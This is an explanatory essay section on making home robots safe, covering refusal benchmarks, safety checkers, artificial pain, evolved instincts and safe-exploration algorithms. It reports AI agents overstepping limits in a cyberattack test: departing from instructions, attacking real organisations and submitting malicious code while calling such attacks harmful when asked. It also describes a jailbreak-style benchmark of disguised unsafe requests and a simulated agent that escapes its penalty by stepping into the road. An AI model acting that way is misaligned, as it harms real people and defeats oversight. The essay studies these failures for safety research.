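The company released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, to test whether a robot's planning model refuses disguised unsafe requests. Infobae reports a refusal rate of 99.5% with Gemini 4 Argon, up from 82% with ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives 98.8%, up from 73.5%, and says the benchmark has 1,500 prompts. Argon would therefore have accepted about 8 unsafe requests by Infobae's figure, or 18 by UA.News'. Outside testing has been less reassuring. In 2026, the evaluation company Robocurve found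 that robots given dangerous instructions exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, according to Știrile ProTV.

In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

A model can correctly judge an action harmful when someone asks about it and still take that action during a task. The clearest recent evidence comes from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents departed from their instructions, and they targeted real people and organisations 19 times, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those 19 times, including one in which it submitted malicious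 code to a real software project. In October, the institute reported that the model often called an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately, yet still attacked.

The Mythos 5 result weakens the case for treating a high score on safety questions as evidence of safe behaviour, although Mythos 5 was not controlling a robot and breaking into a computer is very different from squeezing an arm. A home robot might correctly answer that a man should never take his wife's pills, then bring him hers because his own box is empty and its task is to bring pills. *The case for physical AI safety* expresses a related worry. Robots that fail a fifth of the time won't sell, so their makers have to fix them. A robot that does very well in evaluations and then causes an unexpected injury is more dangerous, because people will already have let it into their homes.

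Developers can narrow the gap by letting a robot act only after its orders have been judged safe. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every order against the constitution before the robot's body carries it out. They tested part of this idea by showing a separate model seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, along with pictures of the road. The model caught five of the seven without a constitution or extra prompting, and all seven with one of the generated constitutions. Seven commands are far too few to estimate how often such a check would fail.

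The check also needs reliable information. Sermanet and colleagues left out tests that described the scene only in text, because no constitution can help if the description is false. Similarly, if a woman has refilled her husband's empty medicine box with her own tablets, a robot that reads the label and follows every rule will still give him the wrong medicine.

The robot must also know who is asking, but personal information can affect its decisions in unwanted ways. Lindahl (2025) describes how researchers at King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University tested language models for robots with access to personal details such as gender. Popular models failed several tests of safety and discrimination.

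A checker that reads orders works less well for harms that come from how the robot moves. A language model can assess the order "Give him the tea", but the movements that carry it out are a rapid stream of numbers for the motors, and the grip may become too tight without any change in the order. ER 2 takes in video and sound but outputs only text. It could order the robot to let go after seeing the old man wince, but a force limit in the controller would act sooner. When the planning runs on distant servers, as UA.News reports for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the connection adds further delay. Smaller models can run on the robot itself, but in Jindal and colleagues' tests they were generally worse at recognising danger.

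Stricter refusals would prevent some injuries but also some useful help. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, studied vision-language models that generate forceful robot movements. In two case studies, safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with human body parts. A robot that refuses to grip anyone's arm, for example, could not steady an old man by the arm if he started to fall.

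### What the hospital never sees

NEISS records injuries that bring people to an emergency department. If an old man feels faint after taking his wife's pills and lies down until it passes, NEISS has no record of it. The same is true if he only mentions it to his own doctor a month later, or if he has a bruise too small to seek treatment for. NEISS therefore overrepresents severe and sudden injuries relative to mild or slow ones.

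Hospital records also leave out near misses, because a hospital hears about a spill only when someone is hurt. Near misses would be especially useful to a robot. When a cup tips over and the tea runs into the sink, the moments before the spill look much like the moments before a burn. A safety filter has to recognise those moments, and it could learn about them from a near miss without anyone getting hurt.

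Injury reports also omit all the occasions on which nothing went wrong. The risk of an activity is

number of injuries / number of times people did it

and the reports give only the top line. Suppose they contain 1,000 burns from tea and 10 from fondue. If people drank 100 million cups of tea and ate 100,000 fondues, the risk is one in 100,000 for the tea and one in 10,000 for the fondue. The fondue is ten times as dangerous, although it appears in the reports a hundredth as often. The ASIMOV benchmarks can't correct this, because their makers deliberately changed the proportions of different injuries to cover rare ones better. Models do learn about ordinary life from other text, but people are more likely to write about the cup that burned someone than about the thousands that didn't.

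Other gaps concern injuries that only a robot would cause. A person gripping someone's arm gets tired and usually lets go when the other person screams, but a motor can hold the same force for hours. A robot can also trap a finger in its elbow joint, or lose power and topple onto the person leaning on it. A model may infer some of these dangers from accounts of car doors and falling wardrobes, but there are few reports of humanoids injuring people at home, because so few homes have one. As robots spread, makers could collect reports and share the lessons with every robot, which would prevent repeats, but only after someone had been hurt.

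### No newtons in the notes

Written records are least useful for teaching a robot how hard to grip. A hospital note may describe a bruised forearm and how it happened, but emergency department staff don't know how many newtons caused the bruise. People also use the same word for different amounts of force. A carer holds both an egg and a frail man's arm "gently", but the force needed to support the man would crush the egg.

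Some texts do contain numbers, such as the suggested limit for clamping a forearm, which a language model may have read or could look up. The robot still needs a force sensor and a shield to stay within the limit, but the model could choose among several preset limits according to who is in the chair.

A model trained on medical texts and given an old man's age and medicines can infer that the robot should press less hard on his arm than on his grandson's. It can't infer how much less, because nobody has measured his limits.

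## Pain, inherited fear and whether a robot must be able to suffer

A child learns not to touch a hot kettle without knowing the temperature at which skin burns. Pain usually makes the child pull away while the damage is still small, and remembering the pain helps prevent another burn. Children and other animals also learn to avoid some dangers without getting hurt, by practising movements or watching others. Engineers have built simple versions of these defences into machines. Some researchers think these imitations aren't enough, because nothing can understand harm unless it can be harmed.

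### Life without pain

In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), Cox, Reimann and colleagues explain that pain makes an animal leave a dangerous place and rest an injured limb, and teaches it which situations lead to injury. They examined six children from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain in any part of their bodies. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which doctors diagnosed only in retrospect because the children had limped without complaining. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* reports the same pattern of injuries that follow minor accidents and go unrecognised.

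The children's other senses worked. They could feel touch and pressure and tell hot food from cold, but two of them had been scalded without feeling pain. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy with the same condition. When he was 15 months old, hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without hurting him.

A robot with good force and temperature sensors is in a similar position to the children. They could detect heat and pressure, but the information didn't make them stop. A dangerous reading has to interrupt whatever the robot is doing and change what it does next time.

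Intelligence doesn't fully replace pain. Cox and colleagues began their research after hearing of a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof. They cite him as someone who never learned to avoid severe risks.

### Avoiding an edge without falling off it

In about 1960, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested babies on a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table. A patterned surface lay just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. According to Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson*, they tested 36 crawling babies, whose mothers called to them. Of the 27 who left the centre of the table, only three crawled onto the deep side.

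All these babies could already crawl, so what looks like an inborn fear of heights may not be inborn. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes what happens earlier. Six-month-olds who can't yet crawl stretch out their arms to land when experimenters lower them towards the shallow side. They don't do this over the deep side, so they can see the difference, but they still settle happily on their bellies on the glass there. Babies who have just begun to crawl would plunge off a bed if nobody watched them. Within two to four weeks they avoid edges, and this has little or nothing to do with how often they have fallen.

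To separate the effect of moving from the effect of age, researchers let some babies who couldn't crawl drive a motorised cart with a joystick. They later lowered the babies onto the glass, and heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides for the drivers than for babies without a cart. Anderson and colleagues think that babies who move around learn to balance by watching nearby surfaces stream past at the edges of their vision. At a drop the nearest surface is far away, so the streaming almost stops and the baby feels unsteady.

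This is encouraging for robotics, because harmless practice gave the babies a useful warning. But the warning may not carry over to a new way of moving. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with a real, adjustable drop and an experimenter ready to catch the babies. One-year-olds with months of crawling experience refused to crawl over risky drops, but one-year-olds who had just started to walk stepped off a 90-centimetre cliff, higher than they were tall, in half the trials. Similarly, a robot that gets stronger arms could fail to apply the caution it learned with weaker ones.

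Babies also don't seem to consider how bad a fall would be. Jarrett (2013) reports that infants crossing a gap were wary of narrow bridges, but the height of the drop made no difference. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that there is no compelling evidence that they are afraid. They may just perceive that their bodies can't manage the descent. If so, avoiding a danger doesn't require fear, and a robot that can predict what its body will do may not need it either.

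### Monkeys that learned fear from television

Monkeys can learn to fear a danger by watching others. Susan Mineka and colleagues compared ten rhesus monkeys from the wild with ten from a laboratory. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were clearly afraid of snakes, while most of the laboratory monkeys reacted only mildly, according to PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*. In a later experiment, six monkeys without this fear watched their parents react to snakes, and five quickly became afraid too, according to *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*.

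In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989), Cook and Mineka then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys panicking at a live snake and a large toy snake, and edited the film into two versions. The monkeys made exactly the same movements in both, but appeared to panic at a smaller toy snake in one and at artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

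Afterwards, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or flowers to get food. The researchers timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and recorded 12 signs of distress, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Monkeys that had watched the snake version hesitated much longer over the toy snakes than over wooden blocks, and showed more distress. Monkeys that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers without hesitation. A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, gave the same result for a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit.

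In earlier work, the monkeys had learned about flowers roughly as fast as about snakes when the pictures signalled food, so they hadn't simply ignored the flowers. Because none of the monkeys had met snakes, flowers, crocodiles or rabbits before, Cook and Mineka conclude that the difference in fear very probably evolved. They admit there is little direct evidence that crocodiles prey on rhesus monkeys, and they can't say which features of a toy snake the monkeys respond to.

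If they are right, the monkeys in the laboratory learned easily because earlier monkeys that were slow to fear snakes died more often and left fewer descendants. This inheritance covers only old dangers, so it does not include a fear of someone else's pill box. Cook and Mineka note that people commonly fear snakes and heights but rarely electrical outlets or guns.

The evidence for human babies is weaker. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders and snakes than at pictures of flowers and fish. They interpret this as a readiness to develop fear. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, reject the traditional view that infants' first fears are of snakes, spiders, heights and strangers.

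Watching others can also leave an observer with too little fear. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another experiment by Mineka and Cook, in which monkeys first watched a calm monkey with a snake. When they later watched a frightened one, they learned less fear or none. A robot that has watched thousands of carers calmly serve tea could have a similar problem if its training gives a single recorded scald too little weight.

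### A robot that pulls its hand away

In 2016, the roboticists Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin presented an "artificial robot nervous system" for a robot arm. A sensor in the fingertip registers contact, and a model loosely based on human skin converts the readings into a level of pain. The arm's controller works like an adjustable spring:

force = K(x₀ − x) − Dv + f

Here x is the arm's position, x₀ its target position, K its stiffness, v its speed, D the damping and f an additional push. The pain level changes x₀, K and f. In light pain, the arm draws back smoothly and returns when the contact ends. In moderate pain, it retreats faster and further. In severe pain, it goes limp and supports only its own weight, because it may be damaged and further movement could worsen the damage.

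Kuehn and Haddadin designed these reflexes using existing research on human pain, so nobody had to suffer for the robot to acquire them. The reflexes are therefore another kind of built-in limit, though a graded one. A designer could also subtract the pain level from the robot's reward, which would let the robot learn that a hard blow is worse than a light one. A robot couldn't learn this from the all-or-nothing damage signal that Castellano and colleagues used.

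### Instincts from simulated deaths

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, had a program evolve an instinct instead of designing one. Their simulated agent has two neural networks. A policy network learns during the agent's life and tries out somewhat random movements. An instinct network stays fixed for life and can weaken or redirect those movements. The agent's actual movement is

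a = s · a_policy + (1 − s) · a_instinct

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the instinct network sets separately for each direction of movement. Suppose the policy proposes moving 0.1 units towards a danger zone, while the instinct network proposes moving 0.05 units away and sets s to 0.2. The agent then moves 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02, which is a small step back.

Each agent starts in the middle of a square with four danger zones and has to find one of four goals that it can't see. It loses 10 points for every step inside a danger zone. The program tries 480 agents per generation, copies the best tenth with small random changes, and repeats. Offspring inherit the instinct and the starting policy, but nothing their parents learned during life.

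Grbic and Risi then measured how often agents entered the danger zones while practising, and how close they came to the goals afterwards:

| | Danger-zone violations | Goal score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, nothing inherited | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Inherited policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Inherited policy, instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
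| Inherited instinct, random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct had just as few violations as those with one, but they were often too poor at reaching the goals to be useful. The instinct let agents explore effectively while staying safe. By itself, it was a weak safeguard. A random policy with the evolved instinct entered the danger zones less than half as often as an ordinary learner, but far more often than the complete agent.

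This instinct evolved in simulated agents. Each agent took 2,000 practice steps for each of the four goals, so a single generation took 3.84 million steps, and agents that entered danger zones tended to leave no offspring. This harms nobody as long as the agents can't suffer. But an instinct for handling forearms would have to evolve in a simulator that models when a forearm breaks. The danger zones and goals were also the same in the test as during evolution, whereas an old man moves around and his skin gets thinner.

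### A warning from a parent

Parents teach children that roads are dangerous before they run into one. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) imitated such warnings in a simulated street. An agent has to walk along the pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without any penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no signal that the road is bad.

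The researchers recorded 38 short sequences of movement towards the road and 38 that led elsewhere. A neural network with a memory learned to tell them apart. While the agent walks, the network summarises the last three images as a list of numbers q and compares it with each stored summary m:

similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The network converts these similarities into a probability that the agent is doing what the warning showed. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent loses points, which stands in for fear.

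Episodes could last up to 150 steps. On average, they lasted 115 steps without fear, 129 with the fear threshold at 0.25, 135 at 0.60, and 108 at 0.95, where only a near-perfect match caused fear. These are averages over only five runs. Agents with any of these thresholds almost never reached the goal, even when episodes lasted longer. Their average reward was about 0.001 at most, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

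An earlier version of the fear, based on single images, did harm because it took away a few points in almost every situation, so the agent could limit its losses by stepping into the road. Its episodes lasted 61 steps on average. Designers who add artificial pain to a robot have to make sure the pain stops when the danger does, or the robot may learn to escape the pain in a way they didn't intend.

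The researchers made the warnings by steering a simulated agent towards the road, so nobody had to get hurt. The learning agents still died in some episodes. This follows from the average episode length, which was below 150 steps even though the agents almost never reached the goal. A carer could stage similar warnings for a real robot, for instance by tilting an empty cup over a doll or carrying the wrong pill box towards the old man's chair. Sanchez and colleagues caution that an unbalanced set of examples could teach an agent a bias against a group of people. If most of the dolls had grey hair, the robot might learn to keep away from old people.

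### Steel fingers and thin skin

These methods mostly teach a machine to protect itself, but what damages a machine is a poor guide to what injures a person. If a gripper that can withstand 1,000 newtons squeezes the old man's forearm with 400 newtons, four times the suggested limit, the gripper is unharmed and a pain signal tuned to the gripper's limits stays at zero. Tea hot enough to scald him wouldn't damage a metal finger either.

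The designer can instead set the robot's pain threshold to the human limit. This works for the grip because the finger and the forearm press on each other with equal force, so a fingertip sensor measures the force on both. But the threshold then comes from experiments on volunteers, not from the robot's own vulnerability. The threshold also doesn't help with the pills, because the wrong medicine can't hurt the robot.

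Self-protection can also put the man at risk. When he falls and the robot catches him, his weight pulls hard on its arm. A robot with a simple pain reflex might pull away, or go limp from severe pain, and drop him. A parent in pain will often hold on to a falling child anyway. For a robot to do the same, somebody has to rank the man's injuries above the robot's, because feeling pain doesn't give it that ranking.

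In 2019, the Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada proposed a working hypothesis in which a robot would first experience pain in its own body. A system modelled on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it, would then link the sight of someone else's injury to the robot's own pain. From this the robot could gradually develop empathy and eventually morality.

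This is still a proposal, and one difficulty is that a steel finger isn't hurt by the same things as a human one. A robot that sees tea spill on a man's hand can't learn much from what tea did to its own. The designer would have to translate between the two bodies, which again requires knowing what hurts people. Knowing how pain feels also isn't enough to make someone kind, since people who torture others know how it feels too.

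### Can "harm" mean anything to something that can't be harmed?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese can look up word after word without learning what any of them means. A language model that defines a scald as a burn, and a burn as damage to the skin, might be in the same position.

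Harnad's remedy was to connect some of the words to the ability to recognise things through the senses. A robot that can recognise steam, a spill and reddening skin would meet much of this requirement, even though it can't be scalded. The claim that it must also be vulnerable is stronger. In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. If "harm" means something bad, and nothing is ever bad for the robot, it may recognise every case of harm without understanding what is bad about it.

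Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within limits to survive, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has long argued that feelings tell them how well they are doing. In 2019 he and Kingson Man, also a neuroscientist, proposed building robots from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, and giving them the task of keeping themselves intact. Events would then matter to such a robot because it would have something to lose. They also wanted it to have empathy, since otherwise it would have reason to care only about itself.

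On the opposing view, a robot has the concept of harm if it can recognise new cases of harm, predict what will cause them, compare them with what would have happened otherwise, and avoid them. It doesn't also need to be able to suffer, because nothing else about its inner life affects whether the old man gets burned.

The older children whom Cox and colleagues examined couldn't feel pain, but they knew what ought to hurt, and even acted as if they were in pain after football tackles. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) reports a more systematic study of people who can't feel pain. They rated the pain of imaginary situations described in words much as other people did, and were about as likely to infer pain from faces. But they gave lower and more variable ratings to videos of painful events in which the person's reaction couldn't be seen or heard. Those with more emotional empathy judged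 the pain to be greater, a pattern that didn't appear in the comparison group.

In a 2009 brain-imaging study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, patients who could not feel pain seemed to compensate by taking the other person's perspective, according to The Psychologist. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* reports that Marco Loggia, a researcher not involved in the work, thought the same brain regions might explain how a man can understand menstrual pain.

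So people can understand pain without having felt it. The same may not be true of robots, because these patients had presumably known fear, grief and disappointment and could draw on those, while a robot may have no feelings to draw on. The study also suggests that a robot that has learned about pain from text and faces may judge an injury well when the old man winces, but underrate it when he is asleep, turned away or too proud to complain. Developers can test for this with videos that show an injury but hide the person's reaction.

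Vulnerability is hard to justify as an engineering requirement. It would not teach a robot what human skin can withstand or give it a reason to respect those limits, and a robot can have both the knowledge and the reason without being vulnerable. Haugeland's complaint does point to a real danger, that a robot may know what is harmful and do it anyway, but a shield that blocks the action addresses this more directly than a body that can be damaged.

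### The case against building it

If a robot could suffer, teaching it through pain would itself cause harm. Kuehn and Haddadin's pain level is a number that adjusts a spring, and there is little reason to think it feels like anything. Asada, like Man and Damasio, has something closer to real feeling in mind, but no agreed test would show whether a robot had it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. One of the main worries is scale, because a manufacturer can copy a robot's software into 10,000 machines, and if the original suffers, every copy may too. Evolving instincts would be worse, because each generation puts hundreds of agents through danger and discards most of them.

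A maker who accepts that risk should expect a large benefit, such as a robot that avoids injuries no other method can prevent. Nobody has shown that artificial suffering would provide such a benefit. To protect the old man's forearm, the maker can set a force limit in the controller, which can enforce it without feeling anything.

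## Practising in the real world from a safe start

Even with force limits, simulator training and second-hand knowledge, a robot still doesn't know how hard it may grip one particular old man. It could find out by gripping him gently, asking how it feels, and pressing a little harder next time. This is trial and error again, but it starts with an action the robot's makers know is safe, and it should stop before an error injures him.

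### Widening the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this kind of caution into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It needs at least one safe starting action, a limit, and a bound L on how quickly the outcome can change between similar actions. They wrote the rule for a reward that must stay above a threshold. For discomfort, which must stay below a limit h, a new grip of x′ newtons counts as safe if

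u(x) + L · |x′ − x| ≤ h

for some grip x that is already in the safe set. Here u(x) is the most discomfort that grip x could plausibly cause, given the ratings so far.

Say the old man rates his discomfort from 0 to 10, the limit is 5, and he rates a grip of 10 newtons at 1. If discomfort can rise by at most 0.2 points per newton, it can't pass 5 until the force has risen by another 20 newtons, so the robot may try up to 30 newtons. If he rates 30 newtons at 3, he is 2 points below the limit and the robot may go up to 40. If he rates 40 at 4, it may go up to 45. The steps get smaller as the robot approaches the limit.

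People don't always rate the same grip the same way. SafeOpt handles this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts each action's outcome with a margin of error. The margin is smaller near actions the learner has already tried. If the man's first rating of 1 could really be a 2, the robot may grip with at most 25 newtons. It can then repeat a grip to narrow the margin. SafeOpt tries the action with the widest margin among the safe ones that might be the best or might extend the safe set.

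Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never breaks the limit and gets as close as desired to the best action it can safely reach. But it can't cross a range of unsafe actions to reach safe ones on the other side. If a hold under the elbow is comfortable but every hold between the wrist and the elbow hurts, a robot that starts at the wrist will never find the one under the elbow.

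Researchers tested SafeOpt on existing film ratings and on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where bad settings are often painful. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* full marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations, including *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above the safety threshold. An ordinary algorithm's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. SafeOpt did choose unsafe options in these tests, but only rarely.

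The guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. If the man's discomfort can actually rise by 0.5 points per newton, it could reach the limit at 18 newtons and go past the top of the scale at 30. The robot's first step could then break the limit, even though it followed the rule exactly.

SafeOpt's margins of error also depend on a more technical bound on how smooth the unknown function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that, in practice, there seems to be no way to derive this bound from reasonable prior knowledge, and that a wrong one can easily lead to safety violations. But an extremely cautious bound may leave the algorithm stuck. An overly cautious bound on the slope can do the same. If the robot can change its grip only in steps of 5 newtons, and a bound of 1 point per newton lets it add only 4 newtons, it stays at 10 newtons forever.

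*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a variant whose safety depends on a slope bound like the 0.2 above and a bound on measurement error. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that a slope bound is similarly difficult to estimate, though engineers may find it easier to think about, and proposes learning the smoothness from data instead. For the forearm, a maker could measure how quickly discomfort rises in volunteers. The Mainz tests recorded only the force at which pain began, so this would require new tests that include frail people, whose discomfort may rise faster.

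### Injuries without a warning

This method works only if a mild warning comes before the injury, early enough for the robot to respond. A tightening grip usually gives that warning. But a bruise may not show until the next day, and a man who has lost feeling in his arm might rate a grip that tears his skin as only a 1.

The danger of hot tea rises too steeply with temperature for small steps to ensure safety. Water at 50 °C takes minutes to burn skin badly, but water at 60 °C takes only a few seconds. A robot that served tea slightly hotter each day could not predict the effect of the next few degrees from how the danger had risen at lower temperatures.

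Two white tablets can look alike and have unrelated effects, so the robot can't assume that a tablet resembling the right one is nearly as safe. Any unfamiliar medicine may be far from everything the robot knows, and Liaw and Plaut proved that there is no safe way to explore in that situation.

Doctors test new drugs on people by starting with a small dose and increasing it, but even a small dose can be catastrophic. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an experimental drug called TGN1412, at a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six became critically ill within a day. The doctors had started the infusions only minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. A robot should learn about medicines from labels and pharmacists, never from experiments on the old man.

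### Handing over in time

A grip can be described by one number, but helping a man out of a chair takes a long sequence of movements. For such tasks, researchers often give the robot two policies. One learns the task, and the other, the *recovery policy*, only brings the robot back to a safe position. A *safety critic* decides when to switch. It is usually a neural network that predicts whether the robot is heading for a failure:

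Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · (average Q at the next step)

Here c is the damage signal (1 or 0) and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and a fall is certain in ten steps, Q is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. When Q for the proposed movement exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. A shield also intervenes early, but it calculates the danger from a model, while the critic learns to estimate it from examples.

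In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2022) showed that a real robot could learn in this way with very few falls. They trained a 12.7-kilogram four-legged robot to walk efficiently, to walk with its feet close together, and to balance on two legs. They used fixed rules instead of a learned critic to decide when the recovery policy should take over. For example, it took over for a second if the robot tilted by more than about 15 degrees.

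Yang's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) reports that the robot never fell during 45 minutes of practising the efficient walk or 29 minutes of the catwalk, but fell four times in 28 minutes of balancing on two legs. The paper compares the recovery policy to training wheels. The researchers penalised the robot for needing rescue. In the efficient walk, the recovery policy's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost nothing, so the robot was learning to stay out of danger. In two-legged balancing, the share dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

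A safety policy can take over too late to prevent a mistake. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) simulated a flying drone and a cart balancing a pole, both of which fail if they do nothing. The cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes per run of 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most 7 per million steps. All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over. Switching to the safety policy earlier prevented every mistake, but the cart then reached few of its goals.

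Just before a typical failure, the networks' predictions of danger differed widely. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses this kind of uncertainty. It trains a critic to estimate both the risk and how uncertain that estimate is for lack of evidence, and a recovery policy takes over if either is too high. Shithil and Liu tested this on a real robot arm that was learning to plug a USB connector into a computer's motherboard. Without a recovery policy, the arm entered a forbidden area or pushed too hard an average of 56 times in a three-hour training session. The average was 32 when the recovery policy responded only to risk, and 15 when it also responded to uncertainty. The last version also had the highest success rate at the task, 83%.

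Fifteen events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, which would be far too many if the arm were holding a person. The critic recognised 82% of unsafe runs in the familiar setting, but only 57% after the researchers moved the cables and added unfamiliar objects.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee. The robot starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old recordings, and a limit on the total damage it may do. Before each action, it adds the damage so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further damage if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The robot tries bolder behaviour in a learned world model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. This encourages it to look for better behaviour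 that doesn't require the cautious policy to take over.

With high probability, the expected damage provably stays within the budget throughout training if the cautious policy really is safe and the robot's margins of error about the world are correct. The budget limits only expected damage, so it doesn't rule out a single serious accident.

Even a timely rescue may fail. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) used existing recovery controllers to reduce falls during training by a factor of 21 to 255 in three simulated robots, but in one of them 8.7% of the rescues ended in a fall. A sudden change of policy could also be dangerous if someone is leaning on the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) changes the proposed action as little as possible, using a critic that looks several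 steps ahead. This method has been tested on a simulated four-legged robot, not on one that supports a person.

### Where the first failures come from

A safety critic needs examples of failure before it can predict failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues collected these examples from at least two million steps of simulated practice, where mistakes did no harm. The Google team defined what counted as a fall, tuned the recovery controller in simulation, and then adjusted the trigger on the real robot while it moved at random. Shithil and Liu had people mark the moment of failure in recordings of real runs. They also had people steer the arm through 200 demonstrations of how to recover.

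In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), people deliberately steered a real robot arm into failures for 10 to 20 minutes per task. In one task, the arm had to push an object around a wall, and the object counted as broken if it hit the wall. The researchers trained a critic and a recovery policy on recordings of these failures. With both, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures that needed human help during later practice than an ordinary learner did.

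This is a sensible way to teach a robot about fragile objects, but nobody may steer a robot into breaking a person's wrist. A developer could use a dummy arm with force sensors instead, although tests on people or tissue would still be needed to establish how much force causes injury. Recoveries are easier to stage, since a healthy actor in a ceiling harness could stumble repeatedly while an operator steers the robot to catch him.

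### From one robot to a fleet

Once robots are in homes, near misses can supply some of the missing examples. Suppose 50 cups spill harmlessly for every one that burns somebody. A robot that needs 30 examples could learn from 30 spills, which would include about 0.6 burns on average. If it learned only from burns, 30 people would have to be injured.

Near misses can even help with the pills. If the robot picks up the wife's box and she or a second check of the label stops it, the maker gets an example of the mistake before anyone swallows anything. But if she and the label check both miss the mistake, the robot will record a successful delivery.

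A maker can send what one robot learns to all the others overnight. The lesson that a wet cup slips should apply in every kitchen, but a force that one man finds comfortable may hurt another. Data from a fleet could help more by showing how quickly discomfort rises in many different people, which would give SafeOpt a better bound on that rate. A new customer's discomfort could still rise faster than that of anyone in the data.

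Updates can also spread mistakes. If a faulty update causes one burn in 10,000 handovers of tea, and 10,000 robots each make 20 handovers a day, about 20 people will be burned on the first day. If the maker sends the update to 100 robots first, they will cause one burn every five days on average. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 handovers without an injury, which would take those 100 robots 15 days.

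Weak motors and soft padding make early mistakes less serious. A maker could limit the robot's force at first and raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulates, much as SafeOpt widens its safe set. But, like the babies who had just learned to walk, the robot may not carry its caution over to a stronger body.

Remote operators, like those who help 1X's NEO, can supervise the early stages. NEO's owners can schedule sessions with an operator, according to Market Business News. The operator's corrections could also serve as examples of how to recover from mistakes. But if 10,000 robots each needed ten minutes of help a day, the company would need more than 200 operators working eight-hour shifts. An operator who connects only for scheduled sessions can't help if the man falls at another time, and even one who is already watching may react too late. Operators can also see into the man's home,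 so he needs to know when someone is connected and what the robot records.

Companies have begun to test humanoids outside the laboratory, mainly to find out whether they can do the work. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of household trials, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes where they had not trained. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. These rates don't measure safety, because a robot could knock someone over whether or not it finished making the bed.

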